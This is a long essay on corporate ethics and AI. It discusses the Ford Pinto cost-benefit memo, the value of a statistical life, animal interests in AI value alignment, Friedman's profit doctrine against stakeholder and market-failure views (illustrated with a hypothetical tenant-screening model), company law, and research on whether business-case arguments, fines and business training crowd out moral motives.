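The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's engineers wrote the memorandum in 1973, when the Pinto was already on the road, as part of an argument with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration over a proposed safety standard. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks, far more than the number of Pintos. The $200,000 was the agency's estimate of what a death costs society, not what a lawsuit would cost. It included about $173,000 for lost production and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. The trial judge excluded the memorandum, so Grimshaw's jury never saw it.

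However, this does not clear Ford. The jury did see a report from an April 1971 meeting, at which Ford's staff recommended delaying protective "flak suits" or bladders for fuel tanks from 1974 to 1976. These parts would cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and went ahead to save money. The California Court of Appeal found this evidence sufficient for punitive damages, though it had to interpret the evidence in Grimshaw's favour because Grimshaw had won at trial.

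The Pinto was also less deadly than its reputation suggested. Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, the 1977 article that made the car notorious, estimated at least 500 burn deaths. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the regulator's count in May 1978 was 26 fire deaths in 38 crashes. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures from Schwartz's article showing that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But its death rate in rear-impact fires was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. The comparison is rough, because it includes Volkswagen Beetles, which had no fuel tank at the back, and later Pintos that Ford had modified. Overall, the Pinto was probably about average for its size, but somewhat worse in the kind of crash that killed Gray.

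Whatever its purpose, the memorandum shows how much a cost-benefit result can depend on the value assigned to a death. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $690,000 per death. The 2014 VSL of $9.2 million is roughly $1.6 million in 1972 prices. Using that figure would have raised the total benefit to about $300 million, and the same calculation would have supported the safety standard.

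California law allowed Ford to consider costs. The judge told the jury that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car, or one that could not injure anyone. Even so, jurors may punish a company for weighing costs against safety. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of car accidents, varying whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risks against costs. According to *Corporate Risk Analysis*, a company that followed government practice and put a higher value on life received a larger penalty, because participants used the company's figure as a starting point for their own.

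Perhaps these participants thought that companies should not put a price on lives. They may also have compared one injured person with the few dollars needed to fix one car, and overlooked the millions of other cars that needed the same change. In either case, a company could conclude from such verdicts that it is safer not to write anything down. General Motors, which had lost similar cases, later told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their documents. In 2007 it estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost about $100 million, but there is no evidence that anyone there estimated how many lives the recall would save. The company eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch. If each life is valued at $9.2 million, preventing 11 deaths would have justified the recall.

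### Whose values count

A price based on what people will pay counts only those with money to spend, so it leaves out animals, as does the phrase "human values". An AI system might control the light, feed and temperature in a chicken shed to produce more eggs. Shoppers might pay extra for eggs from healthier hens, but the extra money would measure how much the shoppers care, and the hens might suffer just as much if nobody did.

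The Finnish study cites Ziesche for a claim about profit that Ziesche never makes. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche argues that wanting meat, eggs, leather and land makes people poor judges of animals' interests. Ziesche also points out that the European Commission's expert group mentioned harm to animals in its draft guidelines for trustworthy AI but removed that passage from the final version, which does refer to other living beings.

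Since animals can't answer a survey, Ziesche suggests giving AI systems raw data on the animals' stress hormones, facial expressions and movements. The systems might then find signs of suffering that people have missed or preferred to ignore. Some human bias would remain, because people decide which animals to measure. Ziesche notes that methods based on physical measurements are more advanced for farm animals and pets than for wild animals.

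Even good measurements would be hard to combine, because interests can conflict. An animal may want food that is bad for it, and a fox's interest in eating conflicts with a rabbit's interest in staying alive. Ziesche hopes that a well-designed AI system could help weigh such interests, but warns against giving it too simple a goal. A system that aimed only to reduce suffering could do so by painlessly killing every animal, so Ziesche argues that it must also weigh animals' interest in staying alive.

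## The case for letting profit decide

Executives who weigh profit against harm have to judge how much the harm matters, and people disagree about that. The economist Milton Friedman thought executives should not make such judgements with their companies' money. In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for The New York Times Magazine, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive's job is to earn as much as possible for the owners within the rules of society.

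A hypothetical company sells landlords a model that scores people who apply for flats. It sells a million reports a year at $20 each. The model sometimes matches an applicant with a convicted criminal of the same name, so landlords wrongly reject 3,000 people a year. Each rejected applicant loses about $2,000 in fees and temporary accommodation, or about $6 million in total. The company could prevent these errors by checking a second database, but this would raise the cost of producing a report from $8 to $10 and cut annual profit from $12 million to $10 million. No law requires the check, and landlords won't pay more for it because they have plenty of other applicants.

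### Friedman's premises

Friedman argues that executives work for the shareholders, who own the company, so they should do what the shareholders want, which is usually to make money. Executives may give their own money to a housing charity or resign from a company they dislike, but the company's money is not theirs to give away.

If executives spend company money on a social goal beyond what the law or the company's own interest requires, shareholders get lower returns, customers pay higher prices, or employees earn less. Friedman compares this to a tax, because the executive decides whom to tax, how much to take and how to spend it. In a democracy, those decisions belong to elected governments. Executives also lack the competence to make them, since running a company does not teach anyone how to reduce inflation or what share of the cost one company should bear.

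Friedman says companies pursuing profit must still obey the law and "ethical custom", and compete without deception or fraud. Voters who want stricter limits can change the law.

The premise about employment proves less than it seems to, because nobody can give an employee a right they do not have themselves. If it would be wrong for the shareholders to profit from the mix-ups directly, it is still wrong when they hire an executive to do it for them. The philosopher Joseph Heath makes a similar point about agency theory, the study of people who act on behalf of others. According to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of his 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that agency theory can make a permitted act obligatory but cannot make a forbidden act permissible.

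The tax argument works best against gifts. If the screening company gave $2 million to a museum, its shareholders could fairly complain. But spending $2 million on the check would stop the company from imposing $6 million of losses on applicants, who never voted for those losses either. The economists Hart and Zingales (2022) add in *The New Corporate Governance* that no outcome is neutral even among shareholders, because paying for a safeguard taxes those who only want money, while refusing to pay taxes those who object to the harm.

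Friedman is right that executives know little about inflation, but they usually know a great deal about their own products. The screening company is better placed than any official to find and fix its mix-ups. Its executives have no special expertise in weighing an applicant's loss against a shareholder's gain. That matters in close cases, but it is a poor reason to let applicants lose $6 million to save the company $2 million.

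Much then depends on what "ethical custom" includes, and Friedman does not say. If it includes correcting damaging mistakes about other people, Friedman's own argument may require the check. With a new product, there may be no settled custom yet. Some good conduct is also hard to write into law. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the example of treating workers with dignity.

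### What shareholders want

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that executives should serve shareholders, but they think shareholders want more than money. Some people pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car because they care about animals or pollution. They may want the companies they own to act on the same concerns.

Friedman would reply that the company should pay out its profits and let shareholders give to good causes themselves. This works if individuals can do the same good at the same cost, but it fails when the harm is part of how the company makes its money. Hart and Zingales point out that if Walmart sells the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings, shareholders who give their dividends to gun-control groups may achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines. Similarly, the screening company's shareholders could not use an extra $2 million in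 dividends to undo the mix-ups, because they wouldn't know whom the model had confused with whom.

Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such questions. In their 2022 model, each shareholder gives other people's gains and losses a weight λ between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for their own). A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the screening company would vote for the check when:

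$$-2s+\lambda\left[6-2(1-s)\right]>0$$

The first term is the shareholder's own part of the $2 million cost. The bracket contains the $6 million benefit to applicants minus the cost to the other shareholders.

| Share of the company owned | How much a dollar to others must matter, compared with a dollar of one's own |
|---|---|
| All of it | More than 33 cents |
| A third | More than 14 cents |
| 1% | More than half a cent |

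On this model, small shareholders who care only slightly about strangers would vote for the check, since it costs each of them so little. But the result depends on how responsible shareholders feel for the harm. In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales assumed that shareholders feel responsible only in proportion to their shareholding. Under that assumption, the threshold is 33 cents for everyone.

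Real votes give the theory some support. In 2021, according to Hart and Zingales, 81% of DuPont's shareholders voted for the company to disclose how much plastic it releases into the environment. But disclosure usually costs much less than changing a product, so this vote doesn't show how much profit shareholders would give up.

### Amoral drift

Even if most shareholders would vote for the check, a takeover could remove it. Suppose investors value the screening company at ten times its profit, so it is worth $100 million with the check and $120 million without it. A bidder who cares only about money offers $110 million, intending to drop the check.

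Shareholders who like the check still have reason to sell. Each owns so little that they are unlikely to decide the outcome, so they feel hardly any responsibility for it. If the bid succeeds, the bidder may force those who held out to sell for less than $110 million. If it fails, those who sold can buy their shares back at the lower market price. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder makes $10 million.

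A bidder with a conscience would lose money by adding the check. That bidder would pay at least $120 million for a company without it and end up with one worth $100 million. Takeovers can therefore make a careful company careless but rarely do the reverse, a tendency Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". The drift depends partly on shareholders' moral reasoning. According to an article in ProMarket, it affects shareholders who consider only the consequences of their own choice. Those who followed Kant's rule, and acted only on principles they could want everyone to follow, might refuse to sell.

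Takeovers of this kind have become more difficult in the United States. Delaware law makes it hard to buy out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies also have a "poison pill", a defence that in practice forces a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift persists because boards and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

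### Less scrupulous rivals

Friedman also warns that a company that takes on social responsibilities may lose customers and employees to less scrupulous competitors. This risk is greater when profit margins are thin. If a rival without the check charged $18 a report, the screening company could match that price, pay for the check and still make $8 on each report. If the rival charged $9, the company would lose $1 on each report by matching the price and keeping the check, but make $1 if it dropped the check. Companies with little competition therefore can't rely much on this argument, and Friedman acknowledges that large corporations are more likely than individual owners to have monopoly power.

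Hart and Zingales reply that strong competition can make good conduct cheaper. At $20 a report, the check costs the shareholders $2 million a year. At $9, they would do better to close the company than to run it with the check, and closing would cost them only $1 million. They are therefore more likely to vote against causing the harm at the lower price.

But closing the company helps applicants only if landlords don't switch to a rival that makes the same mistakes. Hart and Zingales recognise this problem in a market with two companies, where the careful one may lose all its customers to a more harmful rival. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway. An executive who thinks it is should at least be able to show that the rival's product is worse, since every company can make the same excuse. A law requiring every company to run the check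 would remove that excuse.

### Managers with several objectives

The economist Michael Jensen defended profit as a way to hold managers accountable. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002), he argued that when the interests of the people a company affects conflict, managers should choose whatever adds most to the company's long-run value. Otherwise they have several objectives and no way to decide between them. Suppose the screening company's board asks its chief executive to improve profit, accuracy and privacy. The chief executive can blame a fall in profit on money spent improving accuracy, and a loss of privacy on the new check's use of more personal data. The board then has no standard for judging that the chief executive has failed.

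Jensen's objection holds against vague instructions, but a board can give precise ones. It could tell the chief executive to make as much money as possible while keeping wrongful rejections below 100 a year. The executive would then have a single goal and a limit that an auditor can check. Long-run value is less precise than it sounds, because nobody can observe it when making the decision. An executive could defend the check as good for the company in the long run, and a successor could use the same argument to drop it.

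Stakeholder theory rejects the assumption that owners come first. In *Strategic Management* (1984), the philosopher R. Edward Freeman defined stakeholders to include anyone affected by a company's pursuit of its goals, which covers rejected applicants. Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston argued in *The Stakeholder Theory of the Corporation* (1995) that stakeholders' interests have value in themselves, whether or not serving them is profitable. They answered the argument from ownership by saying that property rights have never included a right to use property to harm others, and that the principles that justify ownership, such as reward for effort, can also support other people's claims on a company.

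In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) call themselves "friends, not foes, of stakeholder interests" but think stakeholder governance would leave stakeholders worse off. If executives consider stakeholders only as a means to long-run profit, the theory changes nothing. If stakeholders count for their own sake, corporate leaders must decide who qualifies and how to settle conflicts between them, and those leaders' pay and career prospects give them strong reasons not to sacrifice profit. The theory also makes it harder for shareholders to hold corporate leaders to account, and may lead the public to believe that new laws are unnecessary.

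As evidence, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined a 2019 statement in which the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Most of the chief executives had signed without asking their boards, and most of the companies' governance guidelines continued to put shareholders first. The economist Colin Mayer objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita were asking what was most profitable, not what was best for society. They replied that they were also asking what was best for society, but did not expect corporate leaders to provide it.

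They make a strong case that the public should not rely on executives' goodwill. But a prediction that most executives will put profit first does not show that doing so is right, and the screening company's chief executive still has to decide whether to pay for the check.

### Profit without market failures

Heath's market failures approach keeps the profit motive on the grounds that society tolerates it for the sake of efficiency. Under ideal conditions, such as well-informed buyers and no externalities, companies that compete for profit produce an outcome in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. When these conditions do not hold, a company can make money in ways that leave society poorer, and under Heath's approach managers must not profit from such failures, as Rauterberg (2016) explains in *The Corporation’s Place in Society*. Heath restated the view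 in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023).

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath's rules for companies include minimising harm to outsiders, sharing information that the other side lacks, and not opposing regulation that corrects market failures. Heath thinks Friedman recognised only some of the conditions that efficient markets need. Applied to the screening company, their views lead to different decisions:

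| Decision | Friedman | Heath |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $2 million to prevent $6 million of losses to applicants | Only if it pays, or if law or ethical custom requires it | Yes |
| Advertise an accuracy rate measured only on people with rare names | No, because it deceives landlords | No |
| Leave known mix-ups out of the sales material | Yes, unless this amounts to deception | No, because landlords can't discover them |
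| Lobby against a law that would require the check | Apparently yes, if the lobbying is lawful and honest | No |
| Undercut firms that employ people to screen applicants | Yes | Yes |

Heath's argument protects the applicants here because the check prevents more harm than it costs. If the check cost $10 million, efficiency would no longer require it, but an applicant who had lost a home because their report listed a stranger's conviction might still think the company owed them a correct one.

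In *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2022), the philosophers Endörfer and Larue object to the kind of conduct in the last row. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples, has no savings, and starves when customers switch to a rival's blue apples. Heath's rules permit her loss because it comes from a change in prices, which is a normal part of competition and not a market failure. The human screeners could lose their livelihoods in the same way. Heath argues that the benefits of competition outweigh such harms. Endörfer and Larue reply that in their example the market was already efficient before Ann's ruin, so efficiency cannot justify it.

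They also doubt that executives know enough to act as if imperfect markets were perfect. They suggest that companies should make deals that benefit both sides, but must not discriminate, for example by race or sex, or exploit a market failure if they can foresee significant harm. The screening company could follow this version more easily because it already knows about the mix-ups. Neither version explains why a company would give up lawful profit to keep the market efficient, a problem that the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises.

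### What company law requires

Executives sometimes say that the law forces them to maximise profit. Martin Shkreli, then chief executive of the drug company Turing, said so after raising the price of Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law, because he could have kept the price down without fear of a lawsuit by saying that the increase would ruin Turing's reputation, which it did.

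American courts give directors this freedom through the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed their decision was in the company's interest. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption, for example by showing that directors had a conflict of interest. The screening company's board could therefore approve the check on the grounds that mix-ups might lead to lawsuits or drive landlords away, and a court would be very unlikely to ask whether that forecast was correct.

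Directors take a greater risk if they openly put shareholders second. Henry Ford, for example, stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to spread the benefits of his company's success through cheaper cars and more jobs. Two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a company is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford expand his factories, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

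In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling owners of craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had little interest in making more money from it. They adopted a poison pill against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to protect the site's public-service culture. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the pill, though it did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. The court said that directors of a for-profit company must "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders".

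Hart and Zingales object that this system encourages directors to lie. A board that pays for a safeguard because it is right is safer if it tells shareholders that the safeguard is profitable. Shareholders then cannot debate the real trade-off. American law leaves some room for openly ethical decisions, though. The American Law Institute's principles of corporate governance allow companies to take ethical considerations into account but do not require it, and founders can form a public benefit corporation.

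Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they believe is most likely to "promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members", meaning its shareholders. In doing so they must consider matters including long-term consequences, employees, and the company's effect on the community and the environment. The screening company's directors would have to consider the community, but they could still reject the check if they honestly thought that was best for the company. A rejected applicant could not sue them for breaching this duty, because they owe it to the company.

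### Deciding public questions without a mandate

Even if the law lets executives weigh societal impact, they may not be the right people to do it. Friedman argues that those who want companies to pursue social goals have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and are trying to get their way by "undemocratic procedures". He rejects the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He admits that a free society often frustrates people with good intentions, but thinks this is worth it because such a society also holds back people with bad ones.

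This objection is especially serious for AI because one product can affect more people than many laws do. If most landlords in a country used the same screening model, the executives who approved it would largely decide whether a ten-year-old conviction should keep someone from renting a home. Voters disagree about that, and they cannot vote the executives out. As Hart and Zingales note, companies do not select managers for their social values.

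Companies can also put pressure on elected governments. In 2015 Angie's List cancelled a $40 million expansion of its Indianapolis headquarters in protest at a religious freedom law, which opponents said was aimed at LGBT people. The protest led to an amendment that protected LGBT customers, employees and tenants. Hart and Zingales present this as something a large company can do better than individuals. Friedman could have used it as an example of a company overriding voters' representatives. People who welcomed the result should ask whether they would accept the same pressure from a company with the opposite views.

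A shareholder vote would only partly answer the objection. It would ease Friedman's worry about managers who use social goals for their own ends, as Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out. But people without shares would have no vote. Hart and Zingales themselves imagine shareholders who want the American distributor of an abortion pill to scale back its sales. If those shareholders won the vote, they would be deciding for women who own no shares.

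Letting profit decide would not give voters control either. If the screening company counted old convictions because landlords paid more for reports that counted them, it would make the same public decision for a different reason. A company that lobbies to protect its profits can also make it harder for voters to change the rules. The democratic objection is therefore an argument for laws, and it applies to profit-seeking executives as well as idealistic ones.

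Until there is a law, the objection is strongest where citizens disagree about the goal and customers have few alternatives. It is very weak against fixing the mix-ups, because hardly anyone thinks people should lose a home over a stranger's conviction. The executives could publish how the model treats old convictions, ask applicants as well as landlords what they think, and support a public decision even if it might reduce profits. These steps wouldn't give the executives a mandate, but they would make it easier for the public to overrule them.

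## Whether a profit argument changes the people who hear it

An engineer at the screening company may believe that applicants have a right to accurate reports but tell the chief executive that the database check will prevent lawsuits. The practical defence of the business case is that it persuades executives who are unmoved by moral arguments. If the company adopts the check, applicants keep their flats whatever the executive's motive.

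The argument might also change the executive through crowding out, in which adding a financial motive weakens a moral one. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, cite research suggesting that Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered money for it. Similarly, an executive who would have paid for the check out of concern for applicants might start to see it as an investment and drop it if the return disappoints. The risk depends on the executive, since one who never cared about applicants has no such motive to lose.

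### Executives who already believe it

The practical defence assumes that executives hold back because they doubt that responsibility pays. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-Foundations of CSR*, examined that assumption in four studies of executives and students. They measured belief in the business case through a game in which players predicted a company's financial performance from its social performance, rather than simply asking people what they believed. Players who believe in the business case should predict higher profits for more responsible companies.

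In the first study, of 47 executives, belief in the business case correlated with "fair market ideology", the view that the market economy is fair and legitimate. The next two studies found that this ideology causes the belief, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. That makes sense, because someone who thinks markets are fair will expect them to reward good conduct. IESE Insight's *Social responsibility*, published by Hafenbrädl's business school, adds that people who studied business, economics or law were more likely to hold this ideology. Many senior executives studied one of these subjects.

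The fourth study asked 105 managers and executives how willing they were to invest in social responsibility. Those who thought markets were fair believed more strongly in the business case, which made them more willing to invest. But they also felt less moral outrage about the problems the investments would address, which made them less willing. The two effects cancelled out, so overall they were no more willing to invest than the others.

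If many executives already think responsible AI raises returns, as PwC's survey suggests, more evidence of those returns may not persuade many of them. But the study does not show that financial arguments are useless, since belief in the business case did push managers towards investing. It also doesn't show crowding out, because the lack of outrage was associated with the ideology, not with hearing a financial argument. With only 105 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in willingness.

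Klaus Weber, a management researcher at Northwestern University, suggested to Stanford Social Innovation Review that the obstacle is often a lack of attention. Executives accept the general case for responsibility but pursue only a few of the projects that could be profitable, and they find it easier to approve something that is ready than to innovate. An engineer with a working bias test and a price for running it may therefore have more success than one with a report on the financial benefits of ethics.

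### Moral language and the company's mission

Employees tend to assume managers want to hear about money. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) describes research by Scott Sonenshein, who found that employees discussing social responsibility at work emphasized its economic side and played down its moral side. They did this most with people who had higher status or less interest in the subject.

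Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, tested whether employees are right to do this. They ran three workplace surveys and an experiment in which people responded to a written scenario. The issues included the environment, health care and poverty, according to Michigan Ross. Moral language was the most influential, especially when employees linked it to the organisation's values or mission. For example, at a bank that promises everyone fair access to credit, an engineer could say that a model breaks that promise if it refuses qualified women.

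Mayer and colleagues also looked at why this worked. They found that managers who heard such an argument expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. They found no support for the alternative explanation that the argument inspired managers to do good.

In slides from an earlier stage of the research, Mayer (2016) reported that the business case had no effect across five studies and that the moral case sometimes helped. A chart in the slides shows ratings of effectiveness on an axis from 5 to 6, so the differences it shows are at most one point. Choosing the right words seems to give an employee a modest advantage.

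The surveys may also overstate how persuasive moral language is, because employees chose their own words and may have talked about morality mainly to managers they knew were sympathetic. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the wording. But managers gave up nothing by approving an imaginary request, whereas approving a real request about AI ethics often means delaying their own product.

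Moral language works through guilt, but IESE Insight reports that people who strongly justify the existing system feel less guilt as well as less outrage. Moral arguments may therefore work worst on executives who believe in fair markets, while financial arguments match what those executives already think. Guido Palazzo, a professor of business ethics, proposes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that campaigners challenge that ideology by explaining where markets fail. In the screening company's case, campaigners would explain that rejected applicants cannot take their business elsewhere because the landlord is the customer.

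### How job seekers react to a business case for diversity

A business case can also affect the people it is about. Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, compared two reasons companies give for wanting a diverse workforce, that it improves performance (the business case) and that it is the right thing to do (the fairness case). They used an algorithm to classify statements by Fortune 500 companies and found that the business case was far more common. They then randomly assigned people to read different statements and asked these readers how much they would feel they belonged at the company.

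| Participants | Number | Effect of the business case |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ professionals | 151 | Less belonging than with the fairness case |
| Job seekers in science and technology | 371 | Less belonging among women, but not among men |
| A second sample from science and technology | 509 | The same result among women |
| African American students | 480 | Less belonging than with the fairness case or no reason |
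| African American and white participants | 1,019 | The same result for African Americans, with a smaller change in wording |

The experiments suggest that the business case made people worry that the company would judge them as members of a group. Wellable, a company that sells workplace wellness programmes, says it reduced their sense of belonging by an average of 11% compared with the fairness case. According to The College Fix, women in science and technology also felt less belonging after reading the fairness case than after reading no justification. In London Business School's *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, Georgeac and Rattan advise companies to give no justification at all.

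The effect is more credible because it appeared in several groups, but the same researchers ran all the experiments, and they measured how people expected to feel, not how they felt after taking a job. The result probably applies to some public statements about AI. A disabled applicant who reads that a firm tests its hiring model because "inclusive AI drives growth" may reasonably wonder what will happen if growth slows. But the experiments did not measure whether the business case changed the managers who used it. The advice to give no reason is also little help to someone asking an executive for a budget, because the executive will want a reason.

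### Weak penalties and business decisions

More direct evidence of crowding out comes from experiments with penalties. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) studied dilemmas in which each participant could gain by not cooperating, such as a manufacturer deciding whether to keep to an industry agreement on pollution. In two studies, people cooperated less when penalties were weak than when there were none. The second study suggested that this was because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one, and a small penalty gave them little business reason to cooperate.

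This is a plausible danger for AI ethics programmes. Suppose a company deducts $500 from a manager's bonus for launching a product without a bias test. A manager who used to ask whether the launch was fair to applicants might now ask whether launching a week early is worth $500. However, these studies used hypothetical or artificial choices, and it is less clear how well sanctioning systems work inside real organisations. *The Effects of Investigative Sanctioning Systems on Wrongdoing, Reporting, and Helping* describes empirical knowledge of their overall effectiveness as limited.

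The most famous evidence comes from day care. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine 12 weeks later. Averaging the results for each centre gives:

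| Period | Late arrivals a week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals a week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled, from about 5% of pick-ups to about 10%, and did not fall when the fine ended. The usual interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

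But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no guilt, in which the fine changed what parents knew rather than what they cared about. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine led them to believe that a few shekels was the worst they would face. This explains why they took several weeks to test the limits, and why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since they could not forget what they had learned.

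### Attempts to repeat the day-care result

Later studies have not consistently found that fines backfire. From January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fined parents who were late to collect children from its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell by almost 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the drop to the fine's design. Parents helped plan it, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

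Any of these differences might explain why the French result was the opposite of the Israeli one. The possibility of exclusion fits the information explanation, because French parents knew that something worse than a fine could happen. The emphasis on staff fits the guilt explanation. The French case also had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

In *Is a fine still a price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) used an online survey to ask people how they would behave in the day-care situation and in a similar one about reporting income for tax. Fines reduced bad behaviour in both cases, and people returned to their original behaviour when the fines ended. The researchers found very little sign that fines crowded out social motives. But people may not know how they would behave on a busy afternoon, or may not want to admit it.

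*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) may explain some of the disagreement. Participants accepted payment for a task, and anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Some faced no fine for failing, some a low one and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made people who cared more about others less reliable and selfish people more reliable.

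In a hypothetical company of 50 considerate people and 50 selfish people, a fine might lower the share of considerate people who run a safety check from 80% to 60% and raise the share of selfish people who do so from 40% to 60%. The total would stay at 60 people, but fewer people would now run the check when no fine applies.

Kornhauser and colleagues then had the money go to the experimenter instead of the partner, and considerate people became more likely to do the task. Paying the partner had apparently let them feel that they had bought the right not to do it. Executives at a bank that pays every wrongly refused applicant $500 might come to feel the same way about the bank's refusals.

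These experiments are only indirect evidence about the business case, because they tested fines, which raise the price of an action, and an argument changes only what people think about. The parents also knew the teacher who had to wait, whereas executives rarely meet the people an AI system rejects. Executives may therefore have weaker moral motives for a profit argument to displace. It could displace more in the engineers and ethics staff who care most about applicants.

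### Managers with business degrees

If a single argument has little effect, years of training might have more. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) studied what happens when a chief executive with a business degree replaces one without. Within five years, workers at American listed companies that made this change earned 6% less than workers at companies that had not. The labour share, the part of a firm's output that goes to workers, fell by 5 percentage points. In Denmark, wages were about 3% lower and the labour share fell by about 3 percentage points.

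Under the business-trained managers, profits rose relative to assets by 1.6 percentage points in the United States and 1.5 in Denmark, largely because workers earned less. The managers did not increase output, investment, employment or productivity.

Companies might choose business-trained managers because they already plan to cut wages. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, and found similar results. They also made use of the fact that boards with more MBA graduates are more likely to appoint a business-trained successor. Wages at those companies had not followed a different trend beforehand.

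In the study's most revealing test, managers without business degrees shared the gains when foreign demand for a Danish firm's products rose. A 10% rise in value added per worker led to a 1.7% rise in wages. Managers with business degrees did not raise wages in response. When exports fell, the two groups behaved alike.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that business schools taught these managers to put shareholders first and to see workers as a cost. Business-trained managers do emphasize shareholder value more in their companies' annual reports. But it is harder to rule out that people who dislike sharing profits are more likely to study business. An earlier version, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022), compared Danes who chose business because of role models, and concluded that the education itself was responsible. The 2025 version leaves fuller discussion of this question to a companion paper.

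This study is stronger evidence than the experiments in one respect, because it covers executives making decisions with real money. But a business degree includes much more than the idea that ethics should pay, and the study measured wages, not spending on the safety of outsiders. It supports the general claim that long exposure to one way of thinking can affect how executives treat people, but it does not show that an engineer who writes "protects a $4 million contract" on a budget request will make the finance director more selfish.

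### People who argue for AI ethics inside companies

Staff who work on AI ethics usually have to make their case to colleagues who already think in financial terms. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found that "ethics owners", people whose job was to handle ethics for technology companies in Silicon Valley, worked within an assumption that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. Ethics owners could improve a product but had trouble arguing that the company should give up a profitable one.

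Four years later, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Ethics was hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff relied on. Those who raised ethical problems took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

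People who object in moral terms can therefore harm their careers as well as lose the argument. A manager may decide that an engineer who calls a launch unfair is naive or difficult, and remember it at the next promotion. The same manager would see a warning that the launch might lose a client as part of the engineer's job.

AI staff who rarely mention fairness in interviews such as Roberts and Zarrin's may not be thinking about it. Or they may have learned at work to put moral concerns in business terms, as Sonenshein's employees did with their superiors, and keep doing so when a researcher asks.

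Financial language also causes problems that take longer to appear. A team that defends its bias test as a way to keep a client then has to show that the test does this, and may lose its budget if the client leaves. The team may also fail to recruit colleagues who would have helped for other reasons. The people who would have to build the test are often experienced, values-driven specialists who do not manage others, and Bowles finds that such specialists are often persuaded more by personal reasons than by business ones.

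An ethics team can reduce both risks by giving the profit reason and the moral reason in the same request, and tying the moral one to a promise the company has already made. The engineer at the bank could write that the test protects a contract and that the bank has told customers it treats applicants fairly. Mayer's results suggest that the second reason would be more persuasive, and it would still be on file if the contract ended.

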